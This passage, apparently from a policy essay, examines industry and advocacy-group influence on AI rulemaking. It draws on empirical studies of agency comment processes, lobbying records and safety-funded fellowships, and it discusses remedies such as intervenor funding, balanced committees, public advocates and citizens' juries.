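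A stricter policy would exclude anyone with company ties. The usual objection is that few people understand advanced AI, and most of them have worked for the industry or taken its money. Casper and colleagues, who criticise industry influence, cite research finding that the large majority of computer science professors had received funding or awards from big technology companies, or worked for them. Excluding them all would leave a panel with far less technical knowledge. The pool is small enough that the same people recur. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 article and not one of the five, was also a vice-chair in the group that drafted the Code's transparency chapter.

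The defence is much stronger for past experience than for present interests, because a former engineer may know how a laboratory tests its models without gaining anything from a lenient rule, whereas a current chairman or shareholder may gain a lot.

Crawford and Sobel's model gives a rough idea of how much knowledge is worth giving up for independence. In the earlier example, a regulator who listened to a lab with a bias of 0.1 had an expected loss of 0.031. She would do equally well with an honest adviser whose estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, were typically wrong by about 0.18 (the square root of that loss). An independent expert with smaller errors than this could know much less than the lab and still give more useful advice.

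An independent expert compares less favourably with a lab if the invited person writes the rule rather than advising on it. A lab that set the rule itself would miss the right value by its bias of 0.1, so an independent drafter would do better only if their typical error were below 0.1. If the lab's bias were 0.2, the drafter's typical error could be up to 0.2. So the shortage of experts is a better reason to let people with a small stake draft a technical text than to take advice from someone with a large stake.

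This defence also suits a panel better than a single appointment. A group of thirteen can include several people with company ties if the rest have none and know enough to challenge them. The Commission could have appointed a second envoy from a trade union or a university to work on the same report.

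## Whether participation changes the rules

Readers can compare drafts of the Code of Practice to see how it changed, but not why. Rulemaking by American agencies ought to be easier to study, because agencies publish the proposal, the comments, the final rule and their reasons. Political scientists have studied these records for almost thirty years, but they still disagree about how often comments change a rule and whether comments from business have more influence than others. Nearly all their evidence concerns subjects such as road safety and clean air, because few AI consultations have led to a binding rule.

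### What comments change

In an early study, published in 1998, Marissa Golden read the comments on eleven rules from three agencies, which dealt with the environment, road safety and housing. Businesses wrote most of the comments on the environmental and road-safety rules, but Golden found little sign that they had undue influence. Businesses were often divided, and the agencies seldom made large changes for anyone.

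Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, reached a different conclusion after studying more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They coded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule had moved that way. Business commenters influenced the final rules, but other commenters did not. Business influence was stronger when businesses made up a larger share of commenters. The two studies may be compatible. The other study's eleven rules are too few to reveal a moderate bias, and Yackee and Yackee's rules averaged only about 55 comments each, so they were probably routine rules that few people outside the affected industries followed.

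The comments an agency cites when it explains its final rule can be a misleading measure of influence. In *Hearing, Not Heeding*, Love (2026) analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, separating the binding provisions from the explanatory preamble. About two-thirds of the citations to comments came with no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

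Love's explanation is that agencies write with the courts in mind, so they answer objections carefully even when they do not intend to act on them. Commenters also seem to write with the courts in mind. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes earlier research in which organised groups submitted massive comments, apparently with the aim of "packing the record" for a later lawsuit. Counting citations would therefore overstate the influence of groups that can afford to sue. Love's measure may slightly understate their influence, because a company that fails to change the rule's text can still gain a useful sentence in the preamble about how the agency will interpret it.

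In *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of rules that attracted a lot of public attention, Stuart Shapiro found that agencies made a change more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer language, but much less often when it asked for a change of policy. Agencies gave the most detailed answers to objections to a rule's legal basis but rarely changed policy in response, which fits Love's account.

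*DOCKET* (2026) used a language model to classify the outcomes of 1,000 comments, each paired with a proposed provision and its final version. The final rule used wording from the comment in 13.8 per cent of cases and met the commenter's concern in the agency's own words in another 15.8 per cent. The agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4 per cent, and in the rest the comment only shared a topic with the provision. A human annotator confirmed 80 per cent of the cases of borrowed wording, which would reduce that share to about 11 per cent. Agencies borrowed wording more often in provisions they added after the proposal (26 per cent) than in those they amended (10.8 per cent). These rates produce the overall 13.8 per cent if a fifth of the sampled provisions were new and the rest amended, so the sample probably contained no unchanged provisions. A typical comment would then have less effect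 than these percentages suggest.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) divided rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or an emission limit, because commenters usually contest a single obligation rather than a whole rule. They studied 36 EPA rulemakings between 2010 and 2022 and used a language model to match 70,075 comments to the obligations they addressed. The EPA revised 69 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5 per cent of the others. But among obligations within the same rule, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. Rules that attract many comments seem to change more in general, perhaps because the agency found them harder to write. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference.

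Most of the revisions changed obligations that were not addressed in any comment Fan and Yao analysed. This is weaker evidence against influence than it seems, because they could analyse less than a third of the comments on these rules. Many of the others existed only as attachments, which organisations often use for detailed submissions, and Fan and Yao recovered just 1,634 of those. The attachments they did not process could have discussed these obligations.

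Fan and Yao's comparison of organisations and individuals is also tentative, because they had to guess the type of commenter from the title of each submission. Organisations supplied most of the comments on 87 per cent of the heavily discussed obligations that the EPA only reworded, but on 57 per cent of those it changed in substance. Fan and Yao think the inequality arises before the EPA considers the comments, because only some groups can find and contest an obligation deep in a long rule. They do not conclude that the EPA ignores organisations.

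### Why influence is hard to measure

A group can get a change it wants without having caused it. Agencies often change a great deal between the proposal and the final rule, as Leahey reports in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, although his method matches sentences by their grammatical structure and can count a reworded duty as a new one. Suppose an agency would revise half of its proposed obligations regardless of the comments it received. A trade association that asked for changes to ten of them would see about five change, and could truthfully tell its members that it got half of what it wanted, even though its comments had no effect.

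Groups also choose where to focus their effort, which can distort a comparison in either direction. *Policy Influence* examines whether public pressure campaigns make lobbying of American agencies more successful. Campaigns would look more effective than they are if groups campaigned mostly where they already expected to win, and they would look ineffective if groups campaigned hardest where they were losing.

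A worse problem is that comparing a proposal with the final rule can miss earlier influence. A company that persuades officials before the proposal has little reason to ask for changes later. It may send a short letter of support, and a researcher making this comparison would record no influence. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Susan Webb Yackee (2011) tried to study the stage before the proposal directly by looking at "ex parte" contacts, which are private conversations between officials and interested parties that do not go on the public record. She used government documents and a telephone survey to follow 133 participants in 19 rules from seven transport-related agencies. These conversations were associated with changes to what agencies proposed, even after she accounted for more public ways of taking part.

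Yackee chose rules that had begun with an advance notice, a document in which an agency asks questions before it has a proposal. Some of these rules never went further, so she could look for groups that had stopped a rule as well as groups that had changed one. She found suggestive evidence that private lobbying contributed to withdrawals. Her design still misses rules that lobbying stopped before any notice appeared. These rules leave no docket, so researchers would have to look for them in officials' calendars, emails or memories.

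Interest groups can also influence rules after the comment period closes by lobbying the White House budget office, which reviews major American rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups had. This supports Yackee and Yackee's finding of a business bias, with a much larger sample and at a different stage. However, the association doesn't establish that lobbying caused the changes, since businesses may lobby mainly on rules that the White House already dislikes.

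Influence is also hard to test in AI consultations because many of the 40 dockets that Tran and colleagues collected never led to a regulation that could be compared with the comments. The White House's AI Action Plan resembles the private sector's comments, which is perhaps the closest anyone has come to such a test, but the resemblance doesn't show whether the comments influenced the plan or the White House already agreed with them. Researchers have therefore turned to observers of AI policymaking and to news reports.

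### What experts and journalists report about AI

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each and asked which channels of industry influence mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) | Example from the interviews or the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warnings that regulation would lose the United States an "AI arms race" with China |
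| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | University researchers who depend on companies for computing power |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Information overload | 1 | The many industry comments on NIST's AI risk framework |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Possible stalling in standards bodies |

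Agenda-setting includes more than slogans about China. One interviewee said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have more statistics than anyone else and can produce new ones. Another complained that too much focus on generating text and images leaves police, military and surveillance uses out of the discussion. A company can benefit from either tactic without winning an argument about a particular rule, so comparing drafts would not detect them.

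Only one interview produced an example of information overload, the central problem in Wagner's theory of information capture. Together with Tran and colleagues' citation counts, this suggests that companies influence AI policy more by shaping the questions and withholding information than by overwhelming officials with it.

Interviews suit this subject because most lobbying is private, and people who attended the meetings know things that no document records. But the experts may also have repeated the prevailing view in Washington. Ten of the 17 interviews were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention. The numbers count interviews in which a channel came up, so 15 out of 17 means that nearly everyone thought agenda-setting important, not that it usually works.

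Wei and colleagues supplemented the interviews with public records. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85 per cent of them. In 2023, 77 per cent of the registered meetings about AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. These figures are good measures of access, but they would be evidence of influence only if officials who met more companies later made different decisions from those who met fewer.

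Birhane and colleagues grouped their 27 mechanisms into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in AI companies), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over public debate and knowledge. They then labelled two sets of news articles.

| | Articles that the researchers had shared | Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 25 | 75 |
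| Selection | Random draw from 100 articles collected because they dealt with capture | Search for AI policy news around three AI summits and the AI Act negotiations |
| Articles with no capture mechanism | 0 | 11 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention the "revolving door" between government and industry | 24% | 5% |

Lobbying was more than ten times as common in the first set, so the result depends heavily on the choice of articles. The Reuters figure is also hard to take literally. Advocacy was the second most common answer in Wei and colleagues' interviews, and lobbying probably played a part in more than 3 per cent of the events Reuters covered. Reporters write about lawsuits, speeches and summits, but rarely about a meeting between a lobbyist and an official.

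The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then discussed their differences until they agreed, which is a reasonable way to refine categories but makes the totals less reliable.

Some of the labels cover conduct that is not an attempt to influence rules. Apart from shaping debate, the most frequent category was evasion of existing law, such as alleged breaches of copyright or privacy law. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking the law without trying to influence any official. Birhane and colleagues would answer that unpunished violations eventually become the rule in practice. Their taxonomy would be most useful to an investigator who had access to meeting records and needed a list of things to look for.

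### The defence of industry influence

Even if business does have more influence than other groups, the rules may be better as a result. For example, a regulator might require a report every time an AI system gives a harmful answer. A heavily used system could produce thousands of reports a day, and the serious ones would be hard to find. The company that runs the system would see this problem immediately. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and companies are often the ones who can supply them. If organisations mostly obtain changes of wording, as Fan and Yao's tentative figures suggest, much of their influence may consist of correcting problems like this one.

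One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described a congressional hearing with staff from a cryptocurrency exchange, who mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited their employer. Specialists employed by AI labs probably do the same. Officials who reject everything these specialists say will make avoidable mistakes, but accepting all of it would mean adopting the company's preferences along with its facts.

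Defenders of industry also point out that companies want different things, as they clearly do on open weights. But disagreement helps officials only if they hear about it, and trade associations exist partly to settle disagreements in private. One interviewee called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments defer to it so much. Two others said large companies have more control over what the associations decide.

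*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It predicts that other groups whose incomes AI may threaten, including lawyers, media companies, and the health and education sectors, will be just as eager to sway an AI regulator. A licensing rule that allowed only qualified lawyers to give legal advice with AI would benefit lawyers more than AI companies. Most researchers who study capture in AI policy would miss this, because they have looked mainly for the influence of technology firms.

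AI companies also fail to get some of the rules they want. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked the White House for something similar in March. Forty state attorneys general, seventeen Republican governors and Anthropic's chief executive objected to the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. In September California enacted its law on frontier models, the kind of state law that the moratorium was meant to prevent.

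That Senate vote is hard to explain if AI companies always get their way. But the question was simple enough for the public to follow, and Culpepper would expect business to do badly under those conditions. The companies' loss was also incomplete. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order cannot repeal a state's law, but this one gave the companies part of what the Senate had refused them. The case is a poor guide to disputes over compute thresholds or test protocols, because senators are unlikely to face angry voters over them.

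### Safety groups as an organised interest

Other critics think non-profits that warn about catastrophic risks from AI have the most disproportionate influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), whose money comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Two months later Politico reported that staff at RAND, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

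Critics of the groups make two separate charges. The first is that a small network, largely dependent on one donor, supplies staff, research and sometimes draft text, and that its ideas about future catastrophes draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as a subsidy fits this well, since a free fellow is a clear example of a subsidy to a busy office. The second charge is that the rules these groups want would protect the largest AI companies from competition.

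The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the second charge using an old theory about American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol while the shops were shut. On this view, safety groups act like the Baptists by persuading lawmakers that a new technology needs controls, and industry lobbyists then bend the controls to suit established firms. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a similar danger, in which lawmakers anxious about AI seek expertise from the dominant companies because they know they understand little about the technology.

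Horizon says it is non-partisan and takes no policy positions. Its defenders add that fellows answer to the offices that host them, and that Congress has too few people who understand AI. They can also point out that industry funds the same kind of placement. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that some government roles have no public funding or depend on outside money. If so, the alternative to sponsored fellows may be no technical staff.

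These replies do not address the charge about attention. A fellow can be honest, take no instructions from the donor and still think that loss of control over AI matters more than biased hiring software, because she studied it and her friends work on it. Kwak's account of cultural capture applies to her as much as to a former bank employee. Whether fellows change what their offices do is unknown, since offices that already worry about catastrophic risk are more likely to want one. Researchers could test this by comparing offices that received a fellow with those that applied unsuccessfully.

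The policy record suggests that AI safety groups have been better at raising issues than at securing lasting policies. In 2024 safety groups sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting requirement. The groups have also always had far less lobbying capacity than industry.

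The opposition to SB 1047 also fits poorly with the Baptists-and-bootleggers theory, which predicts that established companies will support the controls. Anthropic fits the theory better than the others, since it gave the amended bill qualified support and backed the law that California passed a year later. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic replied that it had supported exemptions for smaller firms, and the heaviest duties in the 2025 law do apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that wanted to keep out start-ups would probably not have supported that exemption, though it might still hope to burden rivals of its own size. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews touched on the use of AI rules against competitors. One expert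 thought developers did not yet have this aim because they had not commercialised their products, which they have since done.

Groups that emphasise present harms also rely on foundations. Birhane's laboratory lists support from the MacArthur Foundation, the Luminate Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, among others. Philanthropy therefore funds much of the argument on both sides about which harms deserve attention.

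In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies use privacy and safety techniques to influence the law. A firm may present encryption or synthetic data as a gain for privacy and then claim that data rules no longer apply to it. Companies can also use evaluations and alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make models behave as intended, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Officials who accept that safety consists of passing certain tests will tend to leave those tests to the people who designed them.

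Yew and Judge expect safety language to produce too little binding regulation, while R Street worries that it will produce too much. US federal policy has so far been closer to what Yew and Judge expect. The largest developers made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and no federal licensing system followed. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. But Yew and Judge's argument rests on how these techniques could serve companies, and showing that a company adopted a technique for that purpose would require internal documents.

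Voluntary practices can also become obligations that companies did not want. Model developers were testing their own systems long before the EU's Code of Practice asked signatories to bring in outside evaluators, and a commissioner now describes outside evaluation as a legal duty. A company that publishes its own safety tests gives regulators a starting point that it chose, but it then has a harder time claiming that such tests are impossible.

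## Designs that widen and balance participation

Nobody can say exactly how much influence companies gain through consultations, but governments can make it easier for everyone else to take part. Since the 1970s, American officials have paid critics to appear at hearings, followed rules on balanced committees and appointed lawyers to represent consumers. More recently, organisers in Britain and Taiwan have brought in people who would probably never have answered a consultation on AI.

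### Paying critics to appear

Intervenor funding pays under-resourced groups to take part in a proceeding, using public money or fees from industry. It addresses the problem Olson described, because nobody has to persuade millions of people to give a few dollars each. The best-documented programme was run by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. From 1975 the FTC could pay for lawyers, expert witnesses and other costs of participating in its rulemaking. Applicants had to speak for an interest that would otherwise lack adequate representation, show that a fair decision required hearing it, and be unable to afford the work. The FTC had not asked for this power. Reason's *Kept Critics* (1981), an attack on the programme, complained that legislators had added the clause at the bill's last stage, without hearings or a floor debate.

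By June 1979 the FTC had committed about $1.9 million to 64 participants in 18 rulemakings, according to *Fiscal Controls in the Federal Trade Commission's Public Participation Program* (1979), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The law professor Barry Boyer found in *Funding Public Participation In Agency Proceedings* (1981) that nearly half of the money went to lawyers and related costs. Some recipients were tiny. Over three years the FTC authorised about $200,000 for a Washington consumer committee with an annual budget of about $2,000 to take part in six rulemakings.

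The mix of witnesses at FTC hearings changed after the 1975 law.

| Witnesses | Hearings before the law | First nine hearings after it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Consumers and consumer groups | 15.3% | 17.8% |
| Government officials | 14.8% | 19.9% |
| Experts | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Others | 5.2% | 6.1% |

The funding cannot explain much of this. Only 6 per cent of the witnesses who answered Boyer's survey expected a consumer group to cover their expenses, and the rise in expert witnesses came almost entirely from two hearings, on food advertising and protein supplements. The lawyers probably made more difference. They cross-examined industry's witnesses, so supporters and opponents of a rule faced roughly equal questioning. Many also had more experience than the FTC's attorneys. They did much less before the hearings, when industry filed 104 of the 107 motions Boyer counted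 and consumer groups filed two. Boyer concluded that nobody could establish whether funded groups had changed the final rules. Only one of the seven rules he studied closely had been decided when he stopped collecting data.

The programme's main weakness was that the agency chose which critics to fund. Officials would not pay for testimony that repeated evidence already on the record or soon to be added, and usually only the staff who had drafted the rule knew what that evidence was. Officials could also exclude groups whose arguments they considered irrelevant. When a Spanish-speaking group wanted money to argue for bilingual notices in food advertisements, the FTC refused because the draft rule did not cover bilingual notices.

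Members of Congress objected more to the politics of the grants. Consumer groups nearly always wanted some kind of rule, and one senator called them the FTC's "kept critics". Boyer thought this objection missed the purpose of the grants, which were meant to offset industry's own spending and so would not be evenly divided between the two sides. A newspaper columnist called the programme a "slush fund", but the FTC's first seven audits disallowed only about 3 per cent of the $677,593 they covered.

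In 1980 Congress limited payments under the FTC's programme for funding participants in its rulemakings to $75,000 per recipient for each rulemaking and $50,000 per recipient a year. It also reserved a quarter of the money for regulated businesses, whose share the original law had capped at a quarter. The programme was vulnerable because many members of Congress were angry with the FTC about its rules in general. Its funding ran out in the early 1980s, under President Reagan, and Congress repealed the FTC's power to pay participants in 1994. Three other federal agencies also had explicit authority to pay participants, according to GAO's *Review of Programs for Reimbursement for Public Participation in Federal Rulemaking Proceedings* (1981), but none built a lasting equivalent.

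California's scheme has run since the 1980s. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates electricity, gas and water companies, decides on payment only after it has ruled. A group must show financial hardship, claim on time and prove that it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The utility pays and recovers the cost from its customers. The largest recipient by far is The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group whose 12 lawyers and five analysts work on about 100 proceedings in a typical year. TURN asked for $26.4 million between 2020 and early 2024 and won $24.8 million, Sforza reported in the *Orange County Register*.

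Paying for results gives officials less room to favour groups that agree with them, and it leaves evidence of what the groups did. For example, TURN argued that a forecast by the utility PG&E lacked supporting data. The CPUC cut PG&E's cost caps for 2025 and 2026 by more than $1.2 billion in total, and later confirmed TURN's contribution. The cut might have happened without TURN, and a lower cap does not necessarily save money, but no comparable evidence exists for any AI consultation.

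However, a group needs savings to wait for payment. On 3 August 2026, CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) still listed unpaid claims from October 2024. EDF's *How Intervenor Compensation Strengthens Utility Decision-Making*, from the Environmental Defense Fund, also identifies the timing of payment as a structural problem. (EDF has an interest in such schemes, and was part of a coalition that won FTC money in the 1970s.)

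Payments also tend to go to a few experienced groups. Under California's separate scheme for hearings on insurance prices, Consumer Watchdog received $1.43 million in 2025. That was almost 97 per cent of the total, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026), and the only other recipient got $47,500. The state's insurance commissioner has proposed changes to diversify the recipients, as Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026) reports. Skilled participation requires some concentration, because groups learn to read a company's figures by appearing every year, but it can mean that officials hear only one organisation's view of the public interest.

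The California test would be hard to apply to most AI consultations, which end in guidance or a summary instead of a reasoned ruling. FTC-style grants in advance would fit better, though officials would again be choosing their critics. The EU avoids a fresh choice each time by giving annual grants to the same four stakeholder organisations. An AI agency that made grants would also have to advertise them. In 1979, ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that the FTC mention the money in its notices and contact groups directly. The FTC had searched systematically for new applicants only after a few groups had received a large share of the money.

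### Requiring balanced committees

Funding does not help groups that officials never invite. The Federal Advisory Committee Act is meant to prevent such exclusion by requiring American agencies' advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented".

The courts have done little to enforce balance. In 1989 the campaign group Public Citizen challenged a federal committee on food safety whose members included food company employees but no consumer advocates. Two of the three appeal judges rejected the challenge for different reasons, and one of them thought the courts had no standard for measuring balance. The third would have ruled for Public Citizen. Agencies can therefore usually decide what balance means.

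Agencies also decide whether members serve as independent experts or as representatives of a particular interest. Independent experts must go through conflict-of-interest checks, but representatives need not, since they are expected to be partial. GAO reported in 2004 that some agencies had wrongly appointed scientists as representatives of their field, and so had never checked them.

The Act does not cover Congress. In autumn 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer held a series of "AI Insight Forums" and invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. The guest list was fairly mixed, but the meetings were closed, so outsiders could not tell whose arguments went unanswered.

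Whether a committee is balanced also depends on the question it is considering. Meta and Anthropic employees would bring opposing views to a committee on open weights, but the same committee could be one-sided about who should pay when a model causes harm. Equal numbers of seats also don't guarantee equal preparation. A company representative with a team of analysts will be much better prepared than a professor who reads the papers the night before. Intervenor funding is meant to correct this imbalance.

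### Appointing a public advocate

A government can instead employ people to oppose industry full time. In the late 1970s Congress rejected a federal consumer advocacy agency that President Carter strongly supported, but many states set up offices to represent consumers before utility regulators. Gormley studied the results in twelve states for *The Politics of Public Utility Regulation* (1983), comparing these state-appointed "proxy advocates" with "grassroots advocates", who are ordinary citizens' groups.

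Proxy advocates were more effective on complex questions, such as how much profit a utility may make. Grassroots groups did better on simpler ones, such as when a company may disconnect a customer who has not paid. This matches Gormley's later distinction between "board room" and "hearing room" issues. If the same applies to AI, a public advocate would be most useful on compute thresholds and test protocols, and least necessary on sexual deepfakes.

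Later economic research found that regulators allow utilities lower returns in states with a consumer advocate. States that create such offices may already be tougher on utilities, so this does not prove that the advocates caused the lower returns. But an advocate's office has advantages over a campaign group, because its staff appear in every case and its budget doesn't depend on donors. California's Public Advocates Office can also compel utilities to hand over information, which makes it the informed opponent that Krishna and Morgan's model requires.

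The arrangement works less well when the public disagrees. Almost every household wants cheaper electricity, but AI rules divide people who have lost work to AI from people who rely on it, and parents who want strict limits on chatbots from adults who resent them. An AI advocate would have to decide which of these groups to represent. Whoever appoints its head or sets its budget could also influence it, and a government that wanted light regulation could choose someone who agreed.

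### Asking about aims before methods

Specialists also have an advantage because officials often ask technical questions first. When the European AI Office asked whether training compute was the best metric for general-purpose models, respondents had to know what compute was before they could comment on which models should face duties. A two-stage consultation would begin with plain-language questions, such as whether a hobbyist who adapts a free model should have legal duties, or whether respondents would accept a delay of several months in releasing a new model if it halved the chance of a serious accident. Officials would publish the answers, then ask specialists which metric or test best served the aims expressed in those answers.

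Britain consulted the public in two stages on mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that uses genetic material from three people. In 2012 the fertility regulator ran a public dialogue on the ethics, including workshops and a representative survey, while a scientific panel examined safety separately. The government consulted on draft regulations only in 2014, and Parliament approved them the next year. The regulator had reported broad support for the treatment, but most respondents to the 2014 consultation opposed it. Ministers had a reason not to treat that consultation as a referendum, because the 2012 dialogue had reached people who had not volunteered an opinion. A critic could reply that the dialogue let ministers discount opponents who had taken the trouble to write.

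Two stages also give small groups more time. The FTC normally issued an initial and a final notice. When it tried a single notice, for a rule on home insulation, it turned down two groups' requests for research money because it believed there was no longer enough time for the research.

The plain questions have to involve a trade-off, or most respondents will just agree, as they did with the mandatory requirements in the Commission's white-paper questionnaire. Officials could also make the first stage narrow, or ignore its results when companies said in the second stage that the public's aims were unworkable. They would find this harder if they had to state in the final decision which aim they had given up and why.

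### Choosing citizens at random

Even consultations written in plain language mostly reach people who already follow the subject. Citizens' juries and deliberative polls start from a random or near-random sample, give its members information and time to talk, and then ask what they think. Organisers usually pay participants so that people can attend without being well off or already interested in AI.

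In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, was preparing guidance with the Alan Turing Institute on how to explain decisions made with AI. Together with health researchers in Manchester, they commissioned two citizens' juries of 18 people, and each met for five days. Jurors heard from expert witnesses, then chose among three hypothetical AI systems for each of four uses: stroke diagnosis, kidney transplants, recruitment and criminal justice. The systems ranged from a very accurate one that could not explain its decisions to a less accurate one that could.

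Jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical cases, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much. The researchers noted that the public might care less about explanations in healthcare than professionals often assume. The guidance, published in 2020, tells organisations to consider context when deciding what to explain, which fits the juries' main finding. The regulator had also consulted industry, so the guidance cannot be attributed to the juries alone.

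Expert influence returned when the organisers designed the imaginary systems, which made jurors trade accuracy against explanation. Some computer scientists, notably Cynthia Rudin, argue that this trade-off is often a myth and that a model people can understand may be just as accurate. If she is right, jurors thoughtfully answered a misleading question, and they were unlikely to discover the problem in five days of discussion unless a witness raised it.

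In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry held a larger exercise with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on how online platforms should use AI against false information and scams. The ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers whose make-up resembled the population's. They met online in small groups with an automated moderator. According to Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, more than 85 per cent supported a package that included verifying who pays for advertisements and making platforms share responsibility for scams.

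In July 2024 Taiwan's parliament passed a law that requires large advertising platforms to verify advertisers and can make the platforms liable for victims' losses. Few citizens' assemblies have been followed by a law so close to their recommendations. But scams were already a prominent political issue and the cabinet had a bill ready by May, so officials were probably working on it before the assembly met. The sample was also not fully random, because most people who got a text never took part. Selecting volunteers by age or region does not correct for volunteers caring more about the subject.

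Participants in a deliberative poll normally read a briefing document with arguments for and against each proposal. James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who developed the method, has an advisory group with differing views check the document for balance. This works well for values but less well for facts that only companies know, such as how often a detection system wrongly flags an honest advertiser, because critics in the advisory group can't correct figures they can't test. In Taiwan, the ministry that would write the rules also chose the subject. To judge such an exercise, outsiders would need to see the briefing document, a list of who drafted and checked it, and any changes the advisers requested that were not made.

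### Forums that officials did not start

Some groups have organised their own consultations because they doubted the official ones. Canada's People's Consultation on AI responded to the government's 30-day consultation in late 2025. It ran through the first quarter of 2026 and gave communities a guide for holding small discussions at work, at school or in their free time. On 30 March the organisers sent 65 submissions to the prime minister and two other ministers, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. Several were about lost jobs and income. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted compulsory human rights assessments of AI systems in the public sector, and a Vancouver parents' group objected that public debate treated AI as inevitable.

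The government's exercise had drawn thousands of participants, while the People's Consultation received 65 submissions, though a single submission could represent a whole group's discussion. The People's Consultation clearly attracted people who were already worried about AI. Its main advantage was that participants chose their own questions instead of answering a ministry's, but ministers had no duty to reply, which was its main weakness.

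A proposal for the United Nations tries to address that weakness. The co-chairs of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for July 2026, invited written submissions. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies describes one that he and colleagues in the participatory AI field prepared. It asks leaders to create "docking points", fixed places in international meetings where officials must hear and consider the results of citizens' deliberations. Funders would pay for local assemblies and the staff who connect them to the UN, and practitioners would share evidence and briefing materials.

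The proposal responds to how little delegates hear directly from affected people. Davies estimated in *Expanding the Visibility of Public Voice on AI* that direct testimony from them made up less than 1 per cent of what delegates might have encountered at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. This was one attendee's impression, but he pointed out that a symposium held a few days earlier had featured more than 90 presentations on involving the public in AI, so plenty of evidence existed that delegates could easily avoid.

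Docking points would guarantee a hearing but not a response. The submission argues that participation makes governance more resilient to capture, which is plausible if organisers choose participants by lot. It is less plausible if funders decide which assemblies exist, because the organisations that can afford to run assemblies on several continents will mostly be those that large foundations already support. Shared briefing materials could make this worse, since a mistake or slant in one document would reach every assembly that used it.

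### Language models as help for commenters

Language models seem to offer a much cheaper way to widen participation, because almost anyone can ask a chatbot to explain a proposal and draft a reply. Arsenault and Kreps (2026) tested this in *Whose voice counts?* (a different article from the similarly titled analysis of the White House plan). Participants wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model and some without, and reviewers rated the comments.

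The model made writing easier for people at every level of education, and reviewers consistently rated the assisted comments higher. But participants did not report understanding the policy any better, and Arsenault and Kreps add in a later summary that education remained the strongest predictor of understanding. No educational group gained more in ratings than another, so the gap between groups remained.

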